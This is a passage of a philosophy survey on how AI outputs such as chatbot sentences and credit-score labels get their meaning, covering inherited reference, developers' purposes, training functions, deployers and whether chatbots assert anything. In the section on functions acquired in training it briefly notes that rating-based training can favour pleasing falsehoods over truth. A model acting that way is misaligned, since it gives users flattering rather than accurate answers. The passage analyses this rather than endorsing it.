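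Internalists disagree, because they think a word gets its meaning from a concept in an individual's mind. (Baggio and Murphy have written an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen.) An internalist could say that the children mean the same thing by the sentence, but would then find it hard to explain why only one of them has told the visitor the truth.

All the inhabitants of Moor think that their baker was born in 1950, but they are wrong, and their belief doesn't make the sentence true. Past speakers determine whom the output is about, but whether it is true depends on when she was born.

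The developers matter as well, but only because they chose which texts to use. Their purposes make no difference, and the output would have the same content if they had built the model to sell bread. Nor does the content depend on who reads it. If someone on Moor runs a copy of Hale's model and takes the answer to be about her neighbour, she has misread it. (If her question mentions her neighbour by name, however, the answer may inherit the name from the question.)

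If a single model were trained on the texts from both islands, nothing would determine which baker its "Ann Lee" refers to, because the surrounding words are the same in both sets of texts. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate, though they add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale. Under supervaluation, "Ann Lee was born in 1950" would then be neither true nor false, but "Ann Lee was born in 1850" would be false, because it is false of both women.

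The inheritance view clearly satisfies the existence reading of Davidson's argument, which requires that there be some believers. It also satisfies the type reading, provided that sentences with the same spelling can belong to different types. Both islands have believers who use the sentence "Ann Lee was born in 1950", but its truth conditions differ between the islands, so the existence of believers who use that spelling doesn't determine a given output's truth conditions. Stone and Stojnić can answer that the two "Ann Lee" names are different words with different histories, like the two words spelled "racket". The outputs then belong to different sentence types, each with its own community of users.

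The token reading requires each particular output to be linked to a believer's utterance. If a causal link is enough, the view also satisfies this reading, word by word, because each word in the output traces back through training to something people wrote. If a believer must have written or meant the whole sentence, most chatbot output fails the requirement, but Davidson's argument gives little support to so strict a requirement. His later denial that conventions fix meaning is a more serious threat, because the view relies on past usage to settle the meaning of sentences that no past speaker produced.

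Past usage determines less of an output's meaning when the output isn't a sentence. The people who wrote the training text gave "high" and "risk" their meanings, but they didn't decide what a bank's software predicts when it prints "high risk" beside an applicant's name.

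## Developers as the source of content

Banks, railways and weather services used software to write to the public long before chatbots, and the developers' contribution to those systems is easy to see. A programmer writes "Your balance is" into a form letter, and the software adds a figure from the customer's record. Stone and Stojnić list similar systems: railway station signs that summarise how trains are running, programs that turn weather simulations into written forecasts, and programs that turn a match's scoring record into a news story. A sign that reads "The 10.40 is on time" is false if the train is late, because engineers linked the words "on time" to an entry in the railway's data and chose them to match what that entry records.

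Any content that an AI's outputs get from its developers is a familiar kind of derived content. John Searle wrote in 1980 that "our tools are extensions of our purposes". A year later, John Haugeland described how to interpret an automatic formal system, a machine that handles symbols by fixed rules. The interpreter looks for meanings for its outputs that consistently make sense given its inputs and its other outputs. His slogan was that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

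Searle's appeal to purposes and Haugeland's appeal to patterns can give different results. Suppose an engineer swaps two wires by mistake, so that the station sign shows "late" for punctual trains and "on time" for late ones. Its outputs would make perfect sense if "late" meant on time and "on time" meant late. But passengers would say that the sign was wrong, and the engineer would agree. The engineers' purpose and the English meanings of the words together outweigh the pattern.

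Designers don't have to foresee each output to be the source of its content. The bank's programmers decided in advance that "you" would refer to whoever received the letter. Stone and Stojnić compare the letter to a billboard that tells passing motorists "Jesus loves you".

### A purpose that covers every sentence

Stone and Stojnić don't think this explanation extends to today's chatbots. Unlike a station sign, a chatbot generally has no data to put into words. An automatic procedure set its weights, and nobody gave it a grammar that links forms of words to what they convey. When ChatGPT printed "those pieces" to Guinzburg, no designer had decided that it might need to refer to a user's essays, or that these words would be a good way to do it.

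The point about data is weaker for chatbots that look things up. Stone and Stojnić mention in a footnote that developers often add retrieved documents to the text that a model continues and encourage it to paraphrase them. A railway's chatbot might receive the timetable record and print "The 10.40 is on time", just as the sign does. But no engineer wrote a rule for turning the record into that sentence, so the designers still didn't choose its content.

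A developer could reply that she chose one purpose for all the model's sentences. Stone and Stojnić quote 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues on training with human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues wanted language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and by "honest" they meant that models shouldn't fabricate information or mislead users. A newspaper owner who tells her reporters to print the truth doesn't choose their sentences either. But she can leave the meaning to the reporters because they mean something by what they write.

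A developer's aim of printing truths can't give a string a truth condition, because the string must already have one to be true. In the notation used earlier, a developer with this aim wants @ to belong to C(*o*, *c*) for every output *o*, but this doesn't determine what C(*o*, *c*) is. The aim doesn't help with ambiguity either. Suppose a cricket bat is stuck in the window, and a chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window". If the sentence meant whatever best served the developer's aim, it would be about the cricket bat, since that reading makes it true. An ambiguous output would then be true whenever any of its readings was true, so some of the chatbot's mistakes would count as truths.

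A general intention may still help to connect the output with a language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reasonably ask what makes a string English rather than some other possible language. Developers who collect English text, hire English-speaking raters and sell to English speakers clearly intend the output as English, and they can intend this even for sentences nobody has foreseen, just as a club can decide once to keep all its minutes in Welsh. The language then determines that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is about Madrid. Someone who believes in inherited meaning will add that the history of the words already connects the output with English, so the developers' intention may not be needed even here.

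### What SmartCredit's label means

The rules of English determine much less about what a label means when a program prints it beside a name. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage and gives her bank access to her social media accounts and financial history. SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which the bank considers very poor, and the bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness.

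The bank explains that SmartCredit turns about 100,000 numbers describing her into a score by passing them through ten layers of simple calculating units. This doesn't answer her question, because the same network, trained on different cases, could have sorted people by their politics or their favourite films. If SmartCredit does assess credit, that is because its developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we have to look outside the program to find its content. They develop this idea for a simpler output, the label "high risk".

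One obvious view is that a program's output means whatever its developers say it means. Cappelen and Dever give this view to Alfred, a sceptical programmer who thinks philosophers can't help him. In reply, they imagine a program that examines photographs of moles and normally prints "Malignancy chance = 73%". A perverse programmer makes it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead. If his choice fixed the content, he would have turned a medical program into a legal one. Those words already have an English meaning, so Cappelen and Dever add a case without words. A red light blinks when a program detects a stop sign, and the programmer decides, without changing the code, that the blinking will announce a giraffe. If his decision fixed the content, the program would now be a very inaccurate giraffe detector, which would be an odd conclusion.

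These cases show that a programmer's private decision isn't enough, but a published one may count for more. If a car's manual states that a lamp means low fuel, and the factory mistakenly wires it to the oil pressure, drivers will say that the lamp is wrong about the fuel rather than right about the oil.

There are then at least three candidates for what "high risk" means. Suppose that the facts about one bank make them come apart:

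- **Stipulated:** the developers' manual defines "high risk" as a chance of default above 10%.
- **Tracked:** the training cases carry the verdicts of the bank's former assessors, so "high risk" means that those assessors would have rejected the applicant.
- **Needed:** the bank wants to avoid losing money, so "high risk" means that lending to the applicant would lose money on average.

SmartCredit prints "high risk" beside four names. The last three columns give the truth value of the label on each candidate.

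| Applicant | Chance of default | Bank's average result | Assessors' verdict | Stipulated | Tracked | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie | 5% | gains €27,500 | reject | false | true | false |
| Ana | 15% | gains €550 | accept | true | false | false |
| Ben | 5% | loses €1,200 | accept | false | false | true |
| Omar | 15% | loses €4,100 | reject | true | true | true |

Ben is 95% likely to repay, but he wants a large loan with no security. The bank would earn €4,000 if he repaid and lose €100,000 if he didn't, so it would lose €1,200 on average (0.95 × 4,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −1,200). The developers, the assessors and the bank's managers could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether Ben's label is true, because they disagree about C, as in the bat example. If nothing selects among the candidates, supervaluation makes Omar's label true and leaves the other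 three neither true nor false.

Each candidate has a drawback. The tracked content would make "high risk" true of reliable borrowers from a certain district if the assessors used to reject everyone who lived there. Those borrowers could call the label unfair but not false. The needed content can change too easily. If a regulator ordered the bank to reduce the number of defaults, whatever their size, the bank would now need to know who is likely to default, and Ben's label would go from true to false although neither Ben nor the program had changed. The stipulated content avoids both results, but it depends on the manual. If the developers had defined "high risk" as "left-handed" and trained SmartCredit exactly as before, few people would think its labels were about handedness.

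For an ordinary system, the best explanation of what a label means seems to be a published definition that guided the choice of training cases. If so, the label lacks what was earlier called independence of purpose, but the developers still don't decide whether Ben's chance of default is above 10%.

### Anchoring the label in training cases

Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's account, on which a word's reference goes back to the occasion when somebody introduced it. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended anything, so they look for some part of its history that could play the same role, a process they call anchoring. Developers mark each training case as high or low risk, a scoring rule compares the program's answers with the marks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the score. They propose that "high risk" stands for the property the developers trained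 the program to identify.

The marks on the training cases determine which property "high risk" refers to, so SmartCredit can make a mistake by applying the label to someone who lacks that property. If "high risk" simply meant whatever makes SmartCredit print "high risk", every such label would be true.

The marks can be wrong, though. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who goes through old records and marks the people who defaulted. Among thousands of cases, she wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, who repaid. If the label stands for the property all the marked people share, it means something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it stands for the property Pat intended to mark, it means "high risk", but then the theory again relies on a developer's intention. Pat also invents some applicants to get more data. An invented applicant has no real chance of default, so training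 on these cases might anchor the label to the property of being someone Pat would consider high risk.

Even the scoring rule might affect the content. SmartCredit's actual answers are probabilities, and developers can penalise errors in different ways. Suppose Pat has marked an applicant as high risk, but the program gives this a probability of only 0.01. One common rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors for the two possible labels:

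(1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602

Another, log-loss, is in this case minus the logarithm of the probability:

−log₁₀ 0.01 = 2

If the program had given a probability of 0.001, the Brier penalty would have been about 1.996 and the log-loss penalty 3. That greater confidence in the wrong answer would have raised the Brier penalty by less than 2% and the log-loss penalty by 50%.

Cappelen and Dever then suppose that SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. The simplest property that fits its answers well might be high risk by the Brier score, but "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one" by log-loss. They would choose between such theories by asking which gives the people who interpret the program more knowledge, so the bank's lending policy could affect the choice.

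Changing the scoring rule seems unlikely to change what the label is about. Under both rules, a program gets its best average score when its probabilities are correct, so the rules set the same target and differ only in how they penalize errors. Similarly, two weather forecasters can both be talking about rain even if only one would be fired for a confident mistake.

### Which Lucie, and which cause

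Lucie's label also has to be about Lucie. Cappelen and Dever point out that her name may play almost no part in the calculation. SmartCredit receives a set of details, and its output might strictly mean only that someone who fits all of them is high risk. If the bank recorded her salary incorrectly, there may be no such person.

They solve this with an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. In his example, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for Turnip. At first, most of what they associate with the name comes from the man who left. As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source, and "Turnip" comes to refer to him. Similarly, the information in Lucie's application can be about her even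 if some of it is false, as long as she is its dominant source. Cappelen and Dever's formula mentions information a system receives in training. SmartCredit receives Lucie's data only when she applies, so the formula has to cover that data too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection about the many people called Muhammad is easier to answer for SmartCredit than for a chatbot, because each customer's application has its own source. A version of the problem remains if a clerk merges two customers' records. Evans didn't measure a source's dominance by counting facts, and Cappelen and Dever think it depends partly on what interpreters care about, so whom the label is about could depend on the bank's interests.

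A further objection is that some things help cause every output, though no output is about them. The bank's application form and the power supply to its computers both affect each customer's data. A defender of the theory can reply that neither is a source of information about anyone in particular. Lucie's data would have been different if she had missed a payment, whereas the power supply is the same for everybody.

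That reply rules out the power supply but not the bank's own records. When Lucie misses a payment, the bank records it, and SmartCredit receives a number copied from that record. Her behaviour and the record both explain the number, yet the label is about Lucie, not the record. Predicates have the same problem. Pat's typing caused every mark in the training data, and "Pat typed 'high risk' for this case" fits the marks better than any fact about defaults, since it fits A, B and C as well. To explain why the label isn't about Pat's typing, one has to mention why she was typing or what the bank wanted to find out. So the label's causal history leaves several candidates for what it is about, and people's purposes have to narrow them down.

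### Content that nobody can translate

Sometimes no human purpose picks out the right property, because no human has a word for it. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger. Researchers give a program medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and ask it to find the cause. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may have something important in common that no existing word or description expresses. Cappelen and Dever call content of this kind alien.

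They add that a program might express a content of its own even when it uses familiar words, as in "Lucie is high risk". People could still try to talk about the new property by introducing a word, "gloobish", that means "has the feature that the program picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but it is little better than quoting the program. Ideally, "gloobish" would stand for the property itself, as "beech" stands for beech trees even when a speaker relies on experts to identify them. It isn't obvious that people can rely on a program in that way, because deferring to an expert may involve believing that the expert knows more, and a program may not know anything.

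If an output could have alien content, it could be true even if neither the system's developers nor its users understood it. Davidson's interpretation premise rules this out if no interpreter could ever work out the output's truth condition. Cappelen and Dever reply that his method applies only to things with beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have none. Their theory of SmartCredit doesn't require the system to have a mind, although by 2025 they were willing to attribute beliefs to ChatGPT.

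They do recognise that such claims need some justification. In one of their examples, Alex insists that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because a cluster of quartz on the upper left gives rocks their meaning. Alex has to explain how quartz could give rise to truth conditions, but he can't.

We need the same discipline when we interpret programs that make mistakes. Researchers have found that a few bits of coloured tape on an object can make an image recognition program misclassify it. Suppose the stop sign detector stops blinking when somebody puts tape on a sign. We could say that it missed a stop sign, or that it never detected stop signs but some complicated property S of photographs, and was right not to blink. If that second description were always available, no program would ever be wrong. We therefore need a separate reason to believe in the unfamiliar property, such as doctors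 later finding that the patients, birds and weather in the first case were all linked to a single cause of death.

Cappelen and Dever describe a case where such evidence would matter. A program learns to detect cancer from cases that doctors have marked, then keeps adjusting its categories as new data arrive. Eventually its results conflict with many of the original marks. It may have become better than the doctors at finding cancer, found a medically more useful category than cancer, or drifted towards some random feature of blood chemistry. The original marks can't show which has happened, because they are what is in dispute.

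### Functions acquired in training

Training might also give outputs content by giving a function to the internal states that produce them. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about the world, a question they call the vector grounding problem. They propose that rewarding correct outputs during training can give a model's states the function of tracking things in the world.

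The idea comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is what hearts did that helped animals survive, and a heart that fails still has that function. Applied to a model, the explanation goes like this:

1. During training, some internal state tends to occur when a certain condition holds in the world.
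2. This makes the model's answers correct more often, so they earn more reward.
3. The training procedure keeps the weights that produce the state because of this success.
4. The state therefore has the function of occurring when the condition holds, and it misrepresents the world if it occurs when the condition doesn't hold.

How well this works depends on the reward. Training a model to predict the next piece of text rewards it for matching that text, whether or not the text is true. Human ratings are only a partial guide to truth, and even an answer key can contain errors.

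Cappelen and Dever also take an old puzzle about frogs from Jerry Fodor. A frog has visual states that helped its ancestors catch flies. If every small, dark, flying thing around the frog is a fly, its evolution doesn't seem to determine whether those states represent flies or small, dark, flying things. The corresponding question for a chatbot is whether a state's function is to track what is true or what raters approve. When a rater rewards a pleasing falsehood, the two differ, and the training favours approval.

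Because developers choose the reward, they might seem to determine a program's function. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a developer who trains a program to predict which borrowers will default, then changes the feedback to reflect how much money each mistake costs the bank. The program then makes more mistakes about who will default but saves the bank money. It could be described as a less accurate detector of defaults, or as a detector of costly defaults that is no less accurate than before. A theory based on functions favours the second description, even if the words on the screen have not changed.

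Next, she uses the bank's overall financial health as feedback. Profits rise, but when the bank's chief executive asks her what the program looks for in an application, she no longer knows. It isn't enough to say that the program looks for loans that improve the bank's finances. If a human adviser gave that answer, the bank would think he was hiding his method. The reward explains why the program tracks some property, but not which property it tracks.

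Cappelen and Dever consider several sources for a program's purpose, including the designers' intentions, something like survival for the program itself, and the combined goals of people and program. They don't decide between them. The purpose depends on the developers if it comes from the designers' intentions, but if it comes from what the training selected, it can differ from anything the developers had in mind.

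Suppose developers train a model to give river lengths as bare numbers, using an answer key they believe is in kilometres but is actually in miles. The model learns to print "215" for the Thames, which is about 215 miles or 346 kilometres long. The developers intended kilometres, but training kept the weights that gave the right number of miles. The function of the model's internal states therefore depends on the key the developers used, not on what they believed about it. In that sense the function is independent of their intentions, although they caused it.

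It doesn't follow that "215" on the screen means 215 miles. If the manual gives the unit as kilometres, users will call the answer false, as drivers do with the badly wired fuel lamp. The account is more convincing for a model's internal states than for outputs that people read under a published definition.

Training also explains less about the meaning of whole sentences than it first appears to. A rater who rewards "Madrid is the capital of Spain" for being correct has already read it as English, so the reward depends on what the sentence means to her. An answer key in English was likewise written by people who understood it. Training may make the model's states track facts about Spain, but it relies on what English sentences already mean to sort right answers from wrong ones. SmartCredit, by contrast, can learn from which borrowers repaid, and repayment doesn't depend on how anyone reads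 the words "high risk".

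## Deployers, and who asserts what a chatbot says

Many companies that offer a chatbot to the public did not train it. They rent a model from its developer, give it instructions such as "You answer passengers' questions for this airline", and put it on their own website. Such a company, called the deployer, may help determine what an output means through the setting it provides, and it may also be the one who asserts the output. A deployer could do only the first if "we" on its website plainly refers to the company, but the company refuses to stand behind anything the chatbot writes there.

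### What "we" refers to

Suppose that two airlines, Alder and Birch, rent the same model. Alder refunds a fare if the passenger applies within 90 days, and Birch never refunds fares. On both websites the chatbot prints "We refund fares within 90 days", which is true on Alder's site and false on Birch's. If *o* is the sentence and *a* and *b* are the two occasions, then:

C(*o*, *a*) = the set of worlds in which Alder refunds fares within 90 days

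C(*o*, *b*) = the set of worlds in which Birch refunds fares within 90 days

In the example of the two Ann Lees, the models had learned from different people's texts. Here the weights and the training text are the same, and the only relevant difference is whose website the sentence appears on.

Roughly, "we" refers to a group that the speaker belongs to or speaks for. A chatbot may not be a speaker, but an airline's website addresses passengers in the airline's name, and that seems enough to give "we" a reference. The airline doesn't have to intend this each time. Suppose a shop's new owner closes at five and has never noticed a sign, left behind by the previous owner, that reads "We close at six". A customer who arrives at half past five will call the sign wrong, even if he learns that the previous owner did close at six.

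Someone who thinks intentions are necessary could reply that the new owner has a general intention that signs on her shop speak for it. Perhaps she does, but she has no intention about this sign in particular, so the rule for "we" and her ownership of the shop are still needed to determine who "we" refers to on it.

A deployer's mistake can leave a chatbot on one company's site with information about another company. Suppose Birch's staff copy Alder's instructions to the model, including the refund policy, and forget to edit them. The chatbot on Birch's site then prints "We refund fares within 90 days" because of information about Alder. If "we" referred to the dominant source of that information, as Cappelen and Dever suggested for names, the sentence would be about Alder and true. Birch's passengers would say that it is about Birch and false, and they seem right. If the chatbot used Alder's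 name instead, "Alder refunds fares within 90 days" would be about Alder and true on either site.

Deployment can settle how to interpret expressions other than "we". "The pool is open" concerns a different pool on each hotel's site, and "$40" is a different sum on a Canadian site and an Australian one. The setting can also supply the comparison class for "tall", which Hattiangadi and Schoubye thought the speaker's intention had to supply. If a school uniform shop uses a chatbot to advise on sizes, "Malik is quite tall" presumably compares him with children of his age. But the setting often leaves an ambiguity unresolved. If a sports shop's chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window", "bat" could mean the equipment the shop sells or an animal that flew in.

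Birch can also make its chatbot's sentence true by starting to refund fares. That would change the airline's policy but not the content of the sentence. The chatbot wouldn't change the policy by printing the sentence, unless Birch had given it the authority to set that policy. A chairwoman, for example, has this kind of authority when she opens a meeting by saying that it is open.

### Codes and stories

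A deployer might also try to give ordinary words a new meaning. Suppose a hospital's staff agree that when the lobby chatbot displays "The east lift is out of order", it means there is a violent visitor in the building. One night the message appears because there is such a visitor, but the lift is working. A nurse who knows the code correctly concludes that there is a violent visitor, while a patient who reads the same message takes the stairs, wrongly believing that the lift is broken.

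The agreement gave the words a second meaning, but they kept their first because most people in the lobby still read them as English. We therefore have to specify whether we are asking if the output is true in English or true in the code. If the screen hung in a staff room where everyone knew the code, the English reading would matter much less, just as "Gift" on a German label means poison whatever an English speaker takes it to mean. If the deployer had told nobody about the code, its decision would have no more effect than that of the programmer who privately decided that his blinking light signaled giraffes.

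When a chatbot narrates fiction, nobody is putting its sentences forward as true. Suppose a games company deploys the airlines' model as the narrator of a detective story, and the model prints "The last train to York left at ten, and the Duke was not on it." The words must keep their English meanings for players to follow the clues, but a player who relied on the sentence to plan a real journey would have no grounds for complaint. (Whether a sentence about a nonexistent duke is false, or neither true nor false, is an old question about novels.) Williams and Bayne (2024) observe in *Chatting with Bots* that people worry less about false output when the prompt asks for a short fictional story.

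Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats every deployment as a kind of make-believe and calls the outputs "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". The make-believe is "prop-oriented", meaning that people pretend in order to learn about the prop. Someone who says that Lecce is on the heel of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot to tell you where Lecce is. Similarly, passengers might learn about refunds by pretending that the chatbot is an informed clerk. Mallory can still distinguish the airline from the detective game, because passengers pretend that someone is informing them and players pretend that someone is telling a story. Williams and Bayne object that, on this account, a chatbot is not deeply different from a calculator, just a more effective prop.

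### True sentences that nobody asserts

Stories may contain meaningful sentences that nobody asserts, and a sentence can also be true without being asserted. Williams and Bayne mention someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She isn't telling anybody anything, but the sentence is true. If she had named Moundou, another city in Chad, it would have been false, and someone in the room who knew the capital could have pointed this out.

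Logic gives a more general reason. Consider this argument:

1. If Birch refunds fares within 90 days, Tom will get his money back.
2. Birch refunds fares within 90 days.
3. Therefore, Tom will get his money back.

The argument is valid only if "Birch refunds fares within 90 days" has the same content in line 1, where nobody asserts it, as in line 2. The philosopher Peter Geach made this point and credited it to Gottlob Frege. So a sentence doesn't get its content from being asserted.

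A strict version of the view that assertion is necessary for truth-aptness requires each truth-apt token to be asserted itself. The clause in line 1 would then be neither true nor false, which would leave ordinary reasoning with "if" unexplained. A looser version requires only that the token be part of some assertion, as the clause is part of the assertion of line 1. This version can explain that reasoning, but the woman's sentence about N'Djamena would no longer be true, and chatbot output would be neither true nor false whenever it was not part of anyone's assertion.

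This would have strange consequences for deployers. If Birch vouched for what its chatbot printed, "We refund fares within 90 days" would be false. If Birch then added a notice disclaiming everything the chatbot printed, the same sentence would stop being false, even though Birch's policy and the wording hadn't changed. If a chatbot wrongly called a woman a thief, she couldn't describe the statement as false until she found someone who asserted it.

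Birch can only be answerable for something in particular, in this case whether it refunds fares, and one has to know what the sentence says to know what that is. This is an objection to a reply defenders might make, which accepts the results above but holds that words get their content when someone becomes answerable for them.

A much weaker version requires only that the sentence be of a type that people can use to make assertions. Chatbot outputs easily meet this requirement, which resembles the type reading of Davidson's argument. Michael Dummett's idea that the concept of truth exists to regulate assertion, as the concept of winning regulates how people play chess, also supports only this weaker requirement. Even if Dummett is right, a newspaper's chess problem can contain a forced win for White when nobody is playing the position, although there would be no such problems if people didn't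 play chess to win.

None of this refutes Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because they require an intention rather than an assertion. The woman at the microphone asserts nothing, but she intends to say an English sentence.

### What it takes to assert something

Readers who have relied on a false output usually want to know who is answerable for it, and assertion does matter to that question. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes an influential view on which asserting something involves committing oneself to its truth. The disagreement about chatbots is largely over what such a commitment requires.

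Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for assertion. First, whatever makes an assertion must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. A model trained only to continue text fails this condition, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable. Models that developers have trained further for correctness, or for sticking to their sources, may meet it. One might add that deployment can remove this function, since the same model's outputs are supposed to be true on the airline's website but not in the detective game.

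Second, the people a chatbot talks to must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn divide this into three requirements: listeners must keep track of how credible the asserter is, the asserter must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the asserter. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to it. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since it has no interests.

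They illustrate the last requirement with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It therefore meets the first two requirements, but they find it implausible that anyone could sanction it or that it asserts anything. The example is convincing about thermometers, but a deployer such as an airline does have interests, and passengers who stop trusting its website can hurt them.

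Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, similarly argues that language models can't assert anything, but for a different reason. Tiehen accepts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that models trained only on correlations can't understand causes. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. Economists explain this by drought, which led people to pray and also tended to come before rain, but figures on prayer and rain alone couldn't have shown that. Understanding other minds, Tiehen argues, requires understanding how beliefs and desires cause actions. A model that lacks this understanding can't intend to affect a listener's beliefs, which Tiehen considers necessary for assertion.

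Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial. It may not apply here, because a model's training text includes people's explanations of why things happen, perhaps even the economists' own, as well as facts like dates and rainfall. If the argument works, it shows that outputs lack speaker meaning, as Tiehen says. But a sentence can be true without this kind of speaker meaning, as the woman's sentence at the microphone is.

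An argument from morality appears in Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker takes account of what the other person wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this discursive respect.
2. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives such respect ought to return it.
3. Nobody owes it to a chatbot.
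4. So chatbots don't have discursive respect for us, and they aren't cooperative speakers.
5. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.
6. So chatbots can't assert anything.

The second step explains why it would be wrong to ask a lost stranger whether he needs help and then walk off while he is answering. To support the third step, Almotahari points out that a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is responding doesn't owe it an apology. He makes exceptions for young children and others who can't be expected to cooperate, and says that they pass on knowledge in another way.

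The example of the closed tab doesn't prove as much as Almotahari needs it to. Someone who throws away a letter from her bank after the first paragraph doesn't owe anyone an apology either, yet the bank asserted the letter's contents. Walking away is rude only when the other person is present. Almotahari could reply that people owe the bank's staff fair treatment in other ways but owe a chatbot nothing at all. The third step would then rest on a general claim about what chatbots are, and the example would add little support.

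Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have asked why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Almotahari answers that travellers get knowledge from the employee because she cooperates with them, and that they don't get it from the computer in this way. But most travellers don't know or care which one they are hearing. They trust the airport, which wants them to reach the right gate. If respect for the listener is what matters, the airport can respect travellers even if the computer doesn't.

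Almotahari further doubts that a model can know what English sentences mean, since on Dummett's view it would have to know how truth regulates assertion. He also infers that models don't belong to any linguistic community, which would undermine Mandelkern and Linzen's account of how models' words refer. But a sentence can have a meaning even if whatever produced it doesn't know that meaning, as when a photocopier copies a sentence, and the account of models as copiers doesn't require them to belong to a linguistic community.

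Williams and Bayne take a middle position. Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what he did today. He seems to be doing something like asserting that he went to the zoo, although he may only partly understand the word and has little idea of what his listener knows. They call this proto-assertion and compare it to a child's first steps, which aren't quite walking. They argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too. Chatbots' ability to reason about what other people think is brittle, but they switch between informing, recommending, warning and pretending, and they often defend, justify or retract what they have printed. The thermometer with the button can do almost none of this, so Williams and Bayne don't have to count it as a proto-asserter.

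Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since a person has either promised or not. Williams and Bayne reply that children acquire the abilities behind assertion gradually. They are probably right about the abilities, but it is less clear what this implies about answerability. Nobody demands an apology from a toddler who says "zoo!" about a day he spent at the swimming pool. What he says is still plainly false, though whether he asserts it may be a matter of degree.

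In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili suggests that chatbot outputs fit different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

### Speaking through a machine

If a chatbot can't be answerable for what it says, perhaps someone else asserts things through it. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". He models this on a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The request she makes there is her father's. Philosophers call the daughter a proxy and the father the principal.

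Green and Michel applied this to AI in 2022 with the example of a police department whose system issues traffic fines. The department has implicitly endorsed whatever the system produces, so the statement on the ticket is the department's. Yet in a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they say such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. When an airline rents its model, the engineers and the deployer are different parties. The deployer is the better candidate for the party making the statement, because a passenger who has read a false statement about refunds will complain to the airline, and the engineers may never have heard of its refund policy.

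People sometimes commit themselves to statements they haven't seen, which makes it less odd that a deployer could assert a chatbot's sentences without reading them. A manager who tells customers "You can rely on anything Rosa says about your order" is answerable for statements that Rosa hasn't yet made. But such a promise can only cover sentences that have meaning without it, so a deployer's endorsement can explain who is answerable for an output but not where its content comes from.

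Williams and Bayne's first objection to proxy accounts is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal. Few developers promise that everything their chatbot prints is true, and a user who asks it about Chad isn't dealing with anyone who speaks for Chad. They therefore think the police example covers only a small part of what chatbots do.

Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script only relays the principal's assertion. A spokeswoman who chooses her own words makes an assertion of her own about what her principal believes, and people can hold it against her if she gets that wrong. Williams and Bayne think that treating a chatbot as a script reader overlooks how much more chatbots do than talking clocks. But a chatbot that acts like the spokeswoman needs the abilities that proxy accounts were not supposed to require.

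This dilemma is a problem for the view that the chatbot itself does something close to asserting. It is less of a problem for the view that the deployer asserts, since a railway can tell passengers the time through a talking clock. The dilemma leaves out the case of a principal who has written no script and sends no spokeswoman, but has agreed in advance to answer for whatever the system says. An airline that invites passengers to rely on its chatbot is close to this case.

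Löhr argues that proxy accounts still leave some statements that nobody is responsible for. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled. In an early example from 2004, Andreas Matthias describes an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Löhr thinks speech creates a separate kind of gap, because someone who asserts something is responsible for its truth to the particular person she is talking to.

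Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that Amazon sells with a warning that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology, and the assistant was merely a proxy. But suppose the owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technician finds no fault and says the device is still learning. Or suppose the assistant says the sun is shining when it isn't. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible for that sentence, which the engineers had no control over. He concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to the chatbot or say that it doesn't really speak. He prefers to extend the notion.

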